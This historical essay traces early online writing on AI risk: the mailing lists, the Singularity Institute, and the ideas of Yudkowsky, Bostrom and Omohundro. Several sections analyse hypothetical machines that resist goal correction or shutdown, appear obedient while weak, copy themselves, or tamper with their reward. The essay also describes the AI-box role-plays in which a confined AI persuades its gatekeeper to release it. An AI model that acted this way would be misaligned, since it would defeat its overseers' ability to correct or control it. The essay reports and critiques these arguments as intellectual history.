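# Early internet writing on the risks of advanced AI, and why many readers in the 2000s thought it remote from working systems

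## The writers, where they published and what AI could do at the time

Between roughly 1999 and 2012, a small group of writers argued that machines more intelligent than people could be catastrophic unless people designed the machines' goals carefully. They published on mailing lists, on the website of a nonprofit with a handful of staff, and later on blogs. Few of them had built a notable AI system, and no system at the time could do the things that worried them. Most AI researchers who noticed the argument thought it had nothing to do with the programs they were working on.

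The writers had their own vocabulary, most of which is still in use. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, rather than one task. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, credit that definition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who deliberately left open how anyone would build one. The takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. A timeline is a forecast of when some stated level of AI will arrive. It is separate from the speed of takeoff, so a person can expect AGI in a hundred years and still think the takeoff will be over within a week once it starts.

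Early writers used "seed AI" for a program built to rewrite and improve itself until it surpasses people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prolific of them, used "Friendly AI" for both a superintelligent machine whose goals reliably benefit people and the study of how to build one. The movement got its public name from the least precise term, "the Singularity", a supposed point at which machines smarter than people make further change too fast or strange to predict. Writers used the word in several senses, so they often misunderstood each other when they argued.

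The central ideas all predate 1999. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in 1965 that a machine better than anyone at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion", and people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The novelist Vernor Vinge built on Good in a 1993 essay that made the term "singularity" popular. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology endangered the human species and that people should give up developing them. Ray Kurzweil reached nearly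 the opposite conclusion in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he predicted the Singularity for 2045 and trusted open markets to give AI human values. None of this had much scientific standing. As Burden et al. recount, the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" in a book that was itself about threats to civilisation.

### The mailing lists

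The discussion began on the Extropians list, an email forum started in 1991. Max More and Tom Morrow's Extropy Institute ran the list, and most of its members were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome ageing, limited intelligence and other biological limits. AI was one of many subjects, along with cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology, space settlement and libertarian politics. The 2026 project *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* started from an archive of about 130,000 messages that about 2,000 people had sent over roughly eight years.

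Bostrom joined in 1995. In Bostrom (2005), *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, he called the quality of the posts "varied (putting it mildly)", but he thought the best exchanges about future technology were in some respects well ahead of anything in books or journals. As a participant, he is not a neutral judge, but the claim is plausible, if only because so few academics were publishing on the subject.

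Another regular was Robin Hanson, who had done AI research at Lockheed and NASA before retraining as a social scientist, and who taught economics at George Mason University from 1999. In 1998 he tried to have Vinge's idea properly discussed. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists 34 invitees, among them Good himself, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economist Hal Varian, as well as Bostrom and the teenage Yudkowsky. Thirteen people sent comments, Vinge replied, and the argument then moved to the Extropians list, where any member could join in. The early writers therefore had some contact with established scientists, but it was limited, since well over half the invitees sent nothing.

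Yudkowsky turned twenty in 1999 and never went to university. He had written the first version of "Staring into the Singularity" at seventeen, and by now he was impatient with talk. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he announced a new mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He wrote that members of the Extropians list kept complaining that it had too little on what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many bad posts. He wanted AI researchers, science-fiction authors and internet tycoons to join his list, and said he would relax his standards of dedication for "any random millionaire". His rules put philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a given future was desirable off topic. Two years later he published a book-length text on how to make AI safe for humanity.

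SL4 was the most important mailing list for AI. Its first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four". Yudkowsky had proposed grading ideas about the future by how much they unsettle people, and he thought that most people cannot reason coherently about technology too many levels above what they already know, as an early subscriber remembers in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*. Level four, the highest, included superintelligence and the Singularity. Yudkowsky (2002), *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced subjects over the basics. This spared regulars from repeating introductory arguments, but it presumably also made the list unrewarding for sceptics, whose doubts were mostly about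 the basics.

SL4 also hosted the closest thing the group had to an experiment. Some people held that a dangerous AI would do no harm if its makers confined it and communicated with it only through text. On 8 March 2002 Yudkowsky tested this by playing such an AI in a conversation with Nathan Russell, who was meant to keep it confined as its gatekeeper but let it out. David McFadzean also let it out in a second round that July, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The players kept the conversations private, so nobody else could learn what had persuaded the gatekeepers. Two role-plays between people who knew each other from a mailing list are also weak evidence about machines.

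### The Singularity Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation at the centre of this history, began as a plan to build advanced AI. On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity*, in which he described a future and wrote, "I intend to spend my life making it real." That May he released version 2.0a of "Coding a Transhuman AI", his design for a self-improving program, hurrying to finish it for a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation in California. In his announcement, published in Foresight Institute's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* (2000), he gave the paper's size as 179 kilobytes, about the length of a short book. At the gathering Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel talked with him about starting an organisation, and on 27 July 2000 the three of them founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial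 Intelligence. It took its present name in 2013.

MIRI now says openly that its founding goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and its statements from the time support this. Its tax filings from 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It obtained charitable status in April 2001, and in a notice published by the Foresight Institute, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, it described a long-term plan to design, develop and teach the seed AI "which becomes the first transhuman Artificial Intelligence". That July it started work on Flare, a programming language for the purpose, which it cancelled in 2003.

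The institute's turn from building AI to warning about it is harder to date. The word "Friendly" on the filings suggests that its founders cared about the machine's goals almost from the start, but at that stage they treated good goals as a design requirement for a project they meant to go ahead with. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates the real change to late 2002, when he looked back at his AI proposals of 1997 and decided that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have ended in disaster. He concluded that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready to write code", and he adds that a person who admitted this lost a great deal of status among people trying to build AGI.

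That recollection dates from six years after the event, and the institute seems to have changed more slowly than its founder. In April 2003 Yudkowsky was telling SL4 that the institute needed bright programmers, and the old purpose stayed on its tax filings until 2006. Burden et al. think it is unclear exactly when the shift happened, while MIRI gives a range of 2000 to 2003. Whatever the exact date, the people who became known for warning about advanced AI had first set out to build it.

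The institute was tiny for most of the decade, and for years it did little more than support Yudkowsky's research. Tyler Emerson became executive director in 2004. The office moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and the following winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, led a drive that matched donations up to $100,000. From 2006 an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, gave the institute an audience in Silicon Valley, but in 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. It also published few peer-reviewed papers. In March 2012 it had more forthcoming that year than it had published in the previous eleven years combined.

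Bostrom worked in academia. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher David Pearce, partly to rid transhumanism of what critics saw as its cultishness, and in 2005 he became the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. He often wrote about the same subject as Yudkowsky, but he wrote for philosophers, in journals and with footnotes, while Yudkowsky tended to coin his own terms and cite little of the existing literature in AI or philosophy.

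Ben Goertzel was a mathematician who wanted to build AGI himself and did much to popularize the term. His company Intelligenesis was working on a system called Webmind in the late 1990s, and Yudkowsky's rules for the 1999 list gave comments on Webmind as an example of a suitable post. Goertzel called "Creating Friendly AI" the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, and he later served for a time as the institute's director of research. But in 2010 he published a long objection to the institute's central claim, which LessWrong readers discussed under the heading *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

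### The blogs and the main texts

In November 2006 the discussion gained a much more public venue, Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. Hanson and Yudkowsky were its principal contributors. Yudkowsky posted almost daily for long stretches, on probability, cognitive biases, quantum mechanics, ethics and AI, and readers came to call the collected posts the Sequences. He approached AI through psychology because he thought humanity might get only one attempt at superintelligence, so people would have to reason correctly beforehand instead of learning from failed trials.

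In February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the starting content of a new community site, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Blogs, unlike SL4, let strangers argue with the author under each post. The first reply to Yudkowsky's 2008 account of his change of mind was a joking "show us the code". Another commenter told him that stupidity was not why AI researchers ignored him, and that his method was "vague to the point of uselessness".

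The main texts of the period, in order:

- 1996: Yudkowsky, "Staring into the Singularity", a teenage manifesto in favour of getting there.
- 1998: Bostrom, "How Long Before Superintelligence?", a forecast based on estimates of the brain's computing power.
- 2000: Yudkowsky, "Coding a Transhuman AI", version 2, on the design of a seed AI. The first version dates from 1998.
- 2001: Yudkowsky, "Creating Friendly AI", on the goals of such a program.
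- 2002: Bostrom, "Existential Risks", which counts a badly designed superintelligence among the ways humanity could end.
- 2004: Yudkowsky, "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", on whose wishes a superintelligence should carry out.
- 2006 to 2009: Yudkowsky, the Sequences.
- 2008: Yudkowsky, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited.
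- 2008: Stephen Omohundro, "The Basic AI Drives", on why machines with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and gather resources.
- 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky, a debate on Overcoming Bias about the speed of takeoff.
- 2010: Goertzel, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea".

### What AI could do between 1997 and 2012

Anyone who had worked in AI for long by 1999 had lived through at least one "AI winter", a period when funders lose faith because the technology has not delivered what its advocates promised, and money and jobs disappear. Researchers coined the phrase in 1984, by analogy with nuclear winter, with the 1970s in mind. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British research council that AI had not met its aims, and the government cut most of its support for the field. DARPA, the American military's research agency, also became much less generous.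 The second winter came at the end of the 1980s. Wall Street had invested in companies selling AI, many of them makers of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The Los Angeles Times article *2001 Is Near, but 'Hal' Is Not* (1997) describes how those companies crashed when their technology proved too "brittle" for the real world.

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. After the second AI winter, people stopped making such extravagant promises. Two years before Yudkowsky opened his list for Singularitarians, Rodney Brooks of MIT's AI laboratory told the Los Angeles Times that one no longer spoke "in polite society" about building robots with human-level intelligence. The newspaper wrote that nightmares about computers taking control were now "reserved for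 the truly delusional". Many researchers avoided the term AI and said they worked on machine learning, pattern recognition or speech.

According to the same article's rough baseline for January 1997, the smartest computers could not tell a cat from a dog or hold a conversation. Four months later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second on special-purpose chips and scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. The win was an achievement on a task that people had long treated as a mark of intelligence, but nothing in Deep Blue carried over to other tasks, and it would have needed a new program to play draughts.

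Driving was a narrow ability that improved quickly once there was a prize for it. In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cover a course of about 142 miles in the Mojave Desert. Nobody won, and the best entry, from Carnegie Mellon University, drove a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a desert course of 132 miles, and Stanford University's car Stanley won in just under seven hours. The organisers supplied the route as a list of coordinates, and there was no traffic. In 2007 DARPA held the contest in a mock town on a disused air base, with other cars and traffic rules. Six vehicles finished, but driving on ordinary city streets was still a harder problem.

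Speech recognition and translation became useful products but remained unreliable. From 1997, customers could buy software that took dictation at normal speed after adjusting to their voice. Casual speech between strangers was much harder to transcribe. In 2011, a team at Microsoft used a deep neural network for part of the job and cut the word error rate on a standard test of telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. Google opened a free translation service in 2006 that relied on statistics from large collections of translated text, and by 2012 it had more than 200 million users a month. They could usually get the gist of a foreign web page, but the translations were not reliable enough to use for signing a contract.

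In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat the two most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, finishing with $77,147 against $24,000 and $21,600. The questions covered almost any subject and were full of puns, so this looked much more general than chess. Watson searched a large store of text for candidate answers and scored each one on many kinds of evidence. This method did not ensure that an answer fit the category, and in Watson's most famous mistake it answered Toronto to a question in "U.S. Cities".

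AI systems lacked what researchers called common sense, the everyday knowledge that a small child picks up without lessons. Douglas Lenat had been trying since the 1980s to enter this knowledge by hand, one statement at a time, in a project called Cyc. The Los Angeles Times reported that Cyc had inferred that any nonhuman resident of a house is vermin, because it had no information about pets. Lenat said in 1997 that Cyc was close to being able to learn on its own and that its knowledge would then grow much faster, but fifteen years later that faster growth had not come.

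Perception was the other large gap. Ten years after the newspaper's remark about cats and dogs, Microsoft researchers still thought telling them apart was hard enough for computers to base a security test on it. A website would show visitors twelve photographs and ask them to pick out the cats to prove they were human. In 2008 the computer scientist Philippe Golle trained a program that classified 82.7 per cent of individual pictures correctly, enough to pass the whole test about one time in ten.

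The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, involved the even harder task of sorting photographs into a thousand kinds of object. A program got a picture wrong if the right label was not among its five best guesses. The winning error rate was about 28 per cent in 2010 and 26 per cent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a program based on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

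## The Friendly AI writers: why they argued before any system existed

The Friendly AI writers asked what a machine would do if it had goals and was much better than people at reaching them. They did not think Deep Blue was dangerous, but they thought a person could work out part of how such a machine would behave without having one to observe. Their fullest statement is Yudkowsky's (2006) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection on threats to civilisation. He dated his draft August 2006, two years before the book came out.

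Yudkowsky began with AI's bad reputation, which he blamed on how easily people believe they understand intelligence when they do not. Most observers blamed the difficulty of AI, but he pointed out that building a star out of hydrogen is hard too, and astronomers have kept their reputation because they never promised to build one. One of his examples of this false confidence was the early researchers who expected a layered neural network, trained by a method called backpropagation, to turn out "intelligent" for no reason they could spell out. He compared them to alchemists. The example was unlucky, because a layered network trained by backpropagation won the ImageNet contest in 2012, but his warning does not depend on such networks failing. He feared that researchers would one day get an intelligent program to work without understanding it, and would have equally vague reasons for believing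 it friendly.

Yudkowsky wrote that, as of January 2006, there were "no existing major works to cite" on catastrophic risks from AI. He presumably meant technical work, since he did cite Good, Vinge and Bostrom. His search had turned up mostly short, nontechnical papers that shared no major reference except Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. This supported his complaint that hardly anyone was working on the problem, but it also meant that few people had checked his reasoning. He took most of his evidence from evolutionary biology, engineering and nuclear physics.

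### The argument step by step

The argument starts from how alike people are. If an organ needs ten genes and only half the population carries each one, the organ will work in only one individual in 1,024. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal within a species, and people everywhere share the same basic emotions. They predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Yudkowsky thought this habit misleads people about anything that evolution did not build like a human. He pictured all possible minds as a huge map on which humanity is a tiny dot, and wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

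This premise removes a reason to expect kindness from an intelligent machine, and also a reason to expect the resentment of robots in films. Yudkowsky called the jump from what a machine could do to what it will do the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy". His example was the argument that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. A person who argues that AI will wipe out humanity because it could makes the same mistake, since the argument leaves out the motive.

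Yudkowsky used the term "optimization process" to discuss an AI's motives without picturing a person. He meant a system that hits small targets among a vast number of possible outcomes. A weak chess player cannot predict a strong opponent's moves but can predict who will win. In the same way, what a very capable machine brings about depends almost entirely on which outcome it aims at, and it aims at the one its program specifies, whether or not anyone intended it. Some people hoped that the machine would notice what its makers had meant. Yudkowsky replied that "the code is the AI", so there is no separate machine to look over the code and return it if something is wrong.

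Yudkowsky thought the makers could go wrong in two ways. One was technical failure, in which the code does not do what they think it does. His example was a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 100 photographs, half of them with tanks, and it then classified another 100 perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The original photographs of tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admitted that the story might be apocryphal, but people who trained neural networks were familiar with this type of failure.

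In a philosophical failure, the makers get what they asked for, but it is the wrong thing. Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who believes that communism will make people happy and so gives a machine the goal of bringing it about. Even if the machine later learns that communism makes people miserable, it will keep pursuing communism, because the programmer never made happiness its goal.

A test might catch neither failure. While a machine is weaker than its programmers, the easiest way to get a good score may be to do the work they intended. Once it is much stronger, it may have other ways to get the same score, and the programmers will never have seen it choose among them. Yudkowsky made this point against Bill Hibbard's proposal to train machines to value human happiness as they recognised it in faces and voices. In the chapter's best-known line, he wrote that "you are made out of atoms which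 it can use for something else", so the result could be fatal without any malice.

Yudkowsky thought the problem was urgent because an AI might improve itself very quickly. He compared Good's intelligence explosion with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. The team added uranium slowly, layer by layer, but once each fission set off more than one further fission on average, the reaction sustained itself and grew. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement might have a similar threshold, with a huge difference between one improvement leading to 0.9994 further improvements and one leading to 1.0006. After ten thousand rounds, the first chain would have shrunk to about a four-hundredth of its original size, while the second would have grown about four hundredfold. He added that physics would allow a brain to run a million times faster than a human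 one, so that it did a year's thinking every 31 seconds.

The comparison with Fermi's reactor shows how slow research could end in a sudden jump, but nobody could measure an AI equivalent of the neutron multiplication factor that Fermi tracked. Yudkowsky conceded that he had no precise calculation but still thought sharp jumps were likely. Hanson disputed this in their 2008 debate.

If a jump is likely, the goals have to be right before it happens. Programmers normally find mistakes by running a program and fixing what goes wrong, but a machine much cleverer than they are could stop them from fixing it. Yudkowsky therefore called it "misguided or downright suicidal" to say that nobody need worry about Friendly AI because nobody has AI yet. He doubted there would be much warning and thought the necessary mathematics would take years. He also thought it would be too late to add safety to a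 finished design, and compared the problem to the Y2K bug, which arose because programmers had stored years as two digits without thinking about the year 2000. Safety had been missing from the field since 1955, when its founders proposed to spend a summer on topics including language, creativity and self-improvement but did not mention safety.

Caution gave the writers another reason not to wait. A cautious accountant planning a toll bridge assumes that half the expected traffic will come, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, applied the engineer's caution to AI and planned for a takeoff of weeks or hours with no unrecoverable mistake along the way. He also pointed out that, if one simply multiplies probability by the number of people affected, a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster affecting billions weighs as much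 as the certainty of one affecting a few million. That reasoning would justify preparing for any imaginable catastrophe if it were big enough, so it matters whether the 0.1 per cent has any basis. Yudkowsky also wrote that he considered an extremely rapid takeoff the most likely outcome. A reader could reject that forecast and still accept the engineering principle, but he presented the two together and they were easy to confuse.

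### Why a machine would keep the wrong goal

Bostrom gave the standard example in a 2003 essay on the ethics of advanced AI. He imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The goal is not wicked, and in an ordinary factory it is harmless.

Changing a machine's goal once the trouble becomes clear may not work, because the machine can have reason to resist the change. Suppose it always picks the action that it expects to lead to the most paperclips, and its makers now want it to make staples. It expects 1,000 more paperclips if it keeps its present goal and 10 if it lets them make the change. After the change it would pick actions that lead to staples, but it has to decide before the change, when it counts only paperclips, so it resists.

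Resistance may fail, so suppose that if it does, the makers scrap the machine and it produces no more paperclips. If the chance of success is *p*, resisting yields 1,000 × *p* paperclips on average and giving in yields 10, so the machine resists only if *p* is above one per cent. A weak machine would therefore accept correction just as a machine with the right goal would, and the makers could not take obedience as proof that they had given it the right goal.

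By the same reasoning, a machine that really had good goals would try to keep them through every change to its code, just as the paperclip machine would try to keep its bad one. Many people told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible because a clever enough machine would rewrite its own code and remove whatever held it back. He answered that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, uses the same example with Gandhi refusing the pill. A machine might still alter its goals by accident while improving something else, so Yudkowsky hoped it could check each change by formal proof, as engineers already did with computer chips.

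Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, turned these examples into a general claim. In *The Basic AI Drives*, he argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will share certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (Omohundro, 2008). He presented the work in March 2008 at the first conference on AGI, in Memphis, where he told an audience of people trying to build such systems that even a chess robot would be dangerous. He said it would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*).

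He derived this from the robot's goal. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it will try to stay on. More computers and energy would let it play more or better chess, so it will try to get them, and it has no built-in reason to avoid hurting people in the process. Improving its own software would help in every later game, so it will look for ways around any barrier to changing itself. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes how the robot would also object if someone tried to make it play draughts as well, because that would leave less time for chess.

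Omohundro also needed to show that an advanced machine would have a definite goal to protect, and he used an argument from economics. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. He will pay for one ticket after another and end up where he started, with less money. According to a well-known theorem, an agent can avoid such losses only if it acts as though it gave every outcome a numerical value, or "utility", and chose the action with the highest expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). Omohundro thought that a self-improving machine would find and remove its own inconsistencies, and so become more and more like this ideal agent.

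The theorem alone does not support Omohundro's conclusion. A machine that prefers sitting still to anything else is also perfectly consistent, and it threatens nobody. The sociopathic chess player requires the further assumptions that the machine's goal concerns the state of the outside world over a long period and that more resources help achieve it. Omohundro thought this was true of almost all goals. That seems a reasonable guess for goals that somebody would bother to give a powerful machine, but it does not follow from consistency.

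Omohundro listed three exceptions, all of which he considered unusual, to his claim that a machine would protect its goals from change. A machine might have a goal that refers to its own stored goal. It might delete part of its goal to save memory if it expected never to need that part. It might also adopt a taste for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and advertise this to deter attackers. He was less worried than others about "wireheading", in which a machine tampers with its own measure of success, as a laboratory rat presses a lever that stimulates its pleasure centre. A chess robot built to maximise the number in its win counter would simply raise the number. Omohundro's answer was to define the goal as winning games in the world, which assumes that programmers know how to write such a definition.

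*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, denies that Omohundro's argument applies to real machines, arguing that existing AI systems only carry out ordinary algorithms and so do not seek goals. But an ordinary algorithm can search for actions that bring about a result, as Deep Blue did in chess. Omohundro's argument applies only to a machine that can foresee being switched off and do something about it. Deep Blue could not, because it considered only chess moves and had no representation of the off switch or of the engineers who could press it. Omohundro did say "sufficiently powerful", but his example of a chess robot invited readers to think of the chess programs they already had, and his claims were false of those programs.

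### A machine that doubts its own goals

Yudkowsky had worked through the problem of correction seven years before Omohundro's talk. *Creating Friendly AI* considers a machine with three goals whose programmers want to delete one. The machine stops them, because a future self that pursues all three of its present goals is better by those goals than one that pursues only two. The book was mainly an attempt to design a machine that would reach a different conclusion.

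He divided the task into content, acquisition and structure. Content meant getting a particular moral decision right, acquisition meant being able to learn what is right, and structure meant wanting to learn it. He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI. Programmers were nearly certain to make mistakes about content, and a machine with the right structure would help them find and correct those mistakes.

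He introduced the idea with comic sketches in which a programmer tells a machine to love its mommy and daddy, and the machine concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. One version of the machine refuses correction because a corrected machine would make fewer copies. Another also has the goal of keeping the programmer satisfied with its goals, so it offers to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction. A third accepts the correction at once but has already transformed the American Midwest. The last version asks first, because it has misunderstood goals before and a ten-second delay does much less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake.

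Yudkowsky called the mechanism behind this "external reference semantics". The machine treats the description of its goal as a set of hypotheses about something outside itself, which its programmers know more about than it does, rather than as correct by definition. Its belief that the sky is blue works the same way, since changing "blue" to "green" in its memory would not change the sky. A machine whose goal was "whatever my memory lists under Friendliness" could achieve that goal by editing the list, and one that took the present list as final would defend it against its own programmers. A machine that took the list as an approximation to something real would gain nothing by cheating and would have good reason to accept corrections.

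In the book's numerical example, a machine is 90 per cent confident that some action is friendly. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, then, the action is friendly in 90,000 and unfriendly in 10,000. The programmers wrongly call the action unfriendly in 9 of the friendly worlds, and rightly do so in 9,000 of the unfriendly ones. If the machine hears them object, it must be in one of these 9,009 worlds, and the programmers are right in 9,000 of them. Its confidence that the action is unfriendly therefore rises from 10 per cent to 99.9 per cent.

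A machine that was uncertain about its goal would treat its makers' attempt to change that goal as strong evidence that nobody had wanted the 1,000 paperclips, so the paperclips would no longer be a reason to resist. It would also have a reason to keep consulting its makers. In another of Yudkowsky's illustrations, a machine has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly if it asks the programmers what they mean, and a 50 per cent chance if it does not. AI researchers returned to the idea of a machine uncertain about its goal in the mid-2010s.

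Yudkowsky saw that attaching numbers to a machine's goals and calling them probabilities was not enough. If signals from the programmers raise and lower the numbers, the machine may come to pursue the signals themselves, and then it has a fixed goal again. He also saw that the machine's trust in its programmers was circular. It believes them because they told it they were reliable, so if it found an independent reason to suspect them, no further assurance from them could help.

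Yudkowsky wanted the machine to see itself as the product of a chain of causes that began with its makers' intentions. A person who means to type "friendly" and sees "frqendly" on the screen corrects the letter they didn't intend. The machine should likewise correct mistakes in its own programming by restoring what its makers had been trying to write. This required a rule for judging causes: "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes". Yudkowsky considered the rule enormously powerful but also fundamentally flawed, because the chain of causes has no obvious place to stop. He had no machine on which to test any of this, and Hibbard objected in *SIAI critique* that the design relied on probabilistic reasoning where a real intelligence would have to learn from experience.

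### How Yudkowsky came to take failure seriously

*Creating Friendly AI* is surprisingly cheerful. Yudkowsky advised readers not to give up hope too soon when designing for the worst case, and hoped that people would look back and say they had won "cleanly, easily, and with plenty of safety margin". He thought that most stories in which a machine grants a wish with disastrous results came from picturing the machine as a person. He later said that he had noticed the problem by 2001 but did not yet believe in it.

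In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky describes how his thinking changed in stages. As a teenager he treasured the future more than his own life and thought it indestructible. When he accepted that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, he still assumed that if people survived, the Singularity would come and would be too intelligent to go wrong. Then he accepted that somebody had to design the machine's goals, but the possibility of failing had no emotional force for him. He compares himself to a teenager who would never claim to be indestructible but doesn't wear a seat belt. He writes that this changed in late 2002, when a better understanding of optimization made him realise that "Nature was allowed to kill me".

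He had always justified going ahead by arguing that the risk was worth taking, and that if his project slowed down to work on safety, a less careful one would get there first. He gave up this way of arguing because he now thought such reasons could be perfectly sound and everyone could still die. He was not "being graded on a curve", as he put it, so being the best available project would not make his design work. If he could not tell whether a design was dangerous, clever arguments for going ahead would not make it safer.

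Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments. He expected that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also thought solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first was unlikely to build that AGI. Another reader answered that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. But Legg's point about the race is hard to dismiss, because other projects can continue if one careful project stops.

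Yudkowsky wrote this account to persuade readers, and people tend to make the story of how they changed their minds neater than it was. But the two long texts from before and after the date support him. The hopeful book is from 2001. By May 2004 he was listing ways people might wipe out the human species by accident, and calling this much the easier problem.

### Whose wishes to carry out

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) divides Friendly AI into three problems. Yudkowsky thought the hardest was specifying any goal at all that would not automatically kill everyone. He considered keeping a goal stable while the machine rewrites itself relatively straightforward in theory. The essay deals with the third problem, choosing something nice for the machine to do, which he thought was of middling difficulty. He warned readers against spending too much time on this problem and compared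 people who did to revolutionaries who sit in cafés planning the victory party.

Yudkowsky started with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred thinks it is in box A and asks for box A, but it is in box B. Giving him box A follows his instructions but does not help him. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. The idea can extend beyond simple facts. Suppose Fred wants to kill a man called Steve. He says it is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that he hates Steve. If Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at himself once the hatred faded, then killing Steve is not part of his volition.

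Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should work out the volition of humanity as a whole. He described this, in what he called poetic terms, as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we would want to be, having grown up further together. The machine should act only where these improved wishes agree. A strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, so agreement would not be decided by majority vote.

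He added several safeguards. The machine should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake highly for reasons nobody alive can understand, the machine should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, though it might stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. When people's wishes were too confused or unpredictable to work out, it should call a programmer, suspend the process or shut itself down rather than guess.

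Coherent extrapolated volition avoids the communist programmer's mistake of writing a political programme into the machine, and it gives the people who build the machine no more say than anyone else. But Yudkowsky didn't explain the central step. The machine would take all its information about a person's brain, do what he openly called "something complicated", and produce that person's volition. He also assumed, without evidence, that people's improved wishes would agree often enough to be useful. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, recommends the scheme only to people who are extremely confident that they can give an advanced machine a complicated goal.

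### Which premises assumed hand-written programs

Much of the Friendly AI writers' argument applies to trained machines as well as programmed ones, though they often described a machine as if a programmer had typed its goal into a file. Either way, possible minds can differ enormously, and a machine can end up with a goal that nobody intended. Yudkowsky's own example of a technical failure, the tank detector, was a trained network. For the paperclip argument to hold, the machine must have a lasting goal about the world, foresee what would happen if somebody changed that goal, and be able to act on what it foresees. No system of the 2000s met these demanding conditions, but they concern what the machine can do rather than how people made it. Omohundro said explicitly that he did not care whether the builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

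The case for a very fast takeoff depended more on how the machine worked. Yudkowsky expected it to rewrite its own code from scratch, which works best if its ability lies in code that it can read and improve by thinking. In a trained neural network, most of the ability lies in a very large set of numbers produced by training. A clever enough network could still design a better successor, as Good's original argument requires, but training that successor might take data, computers and time. That makes a takeoff within hours harder to believe, though it does not rule out a fast one.

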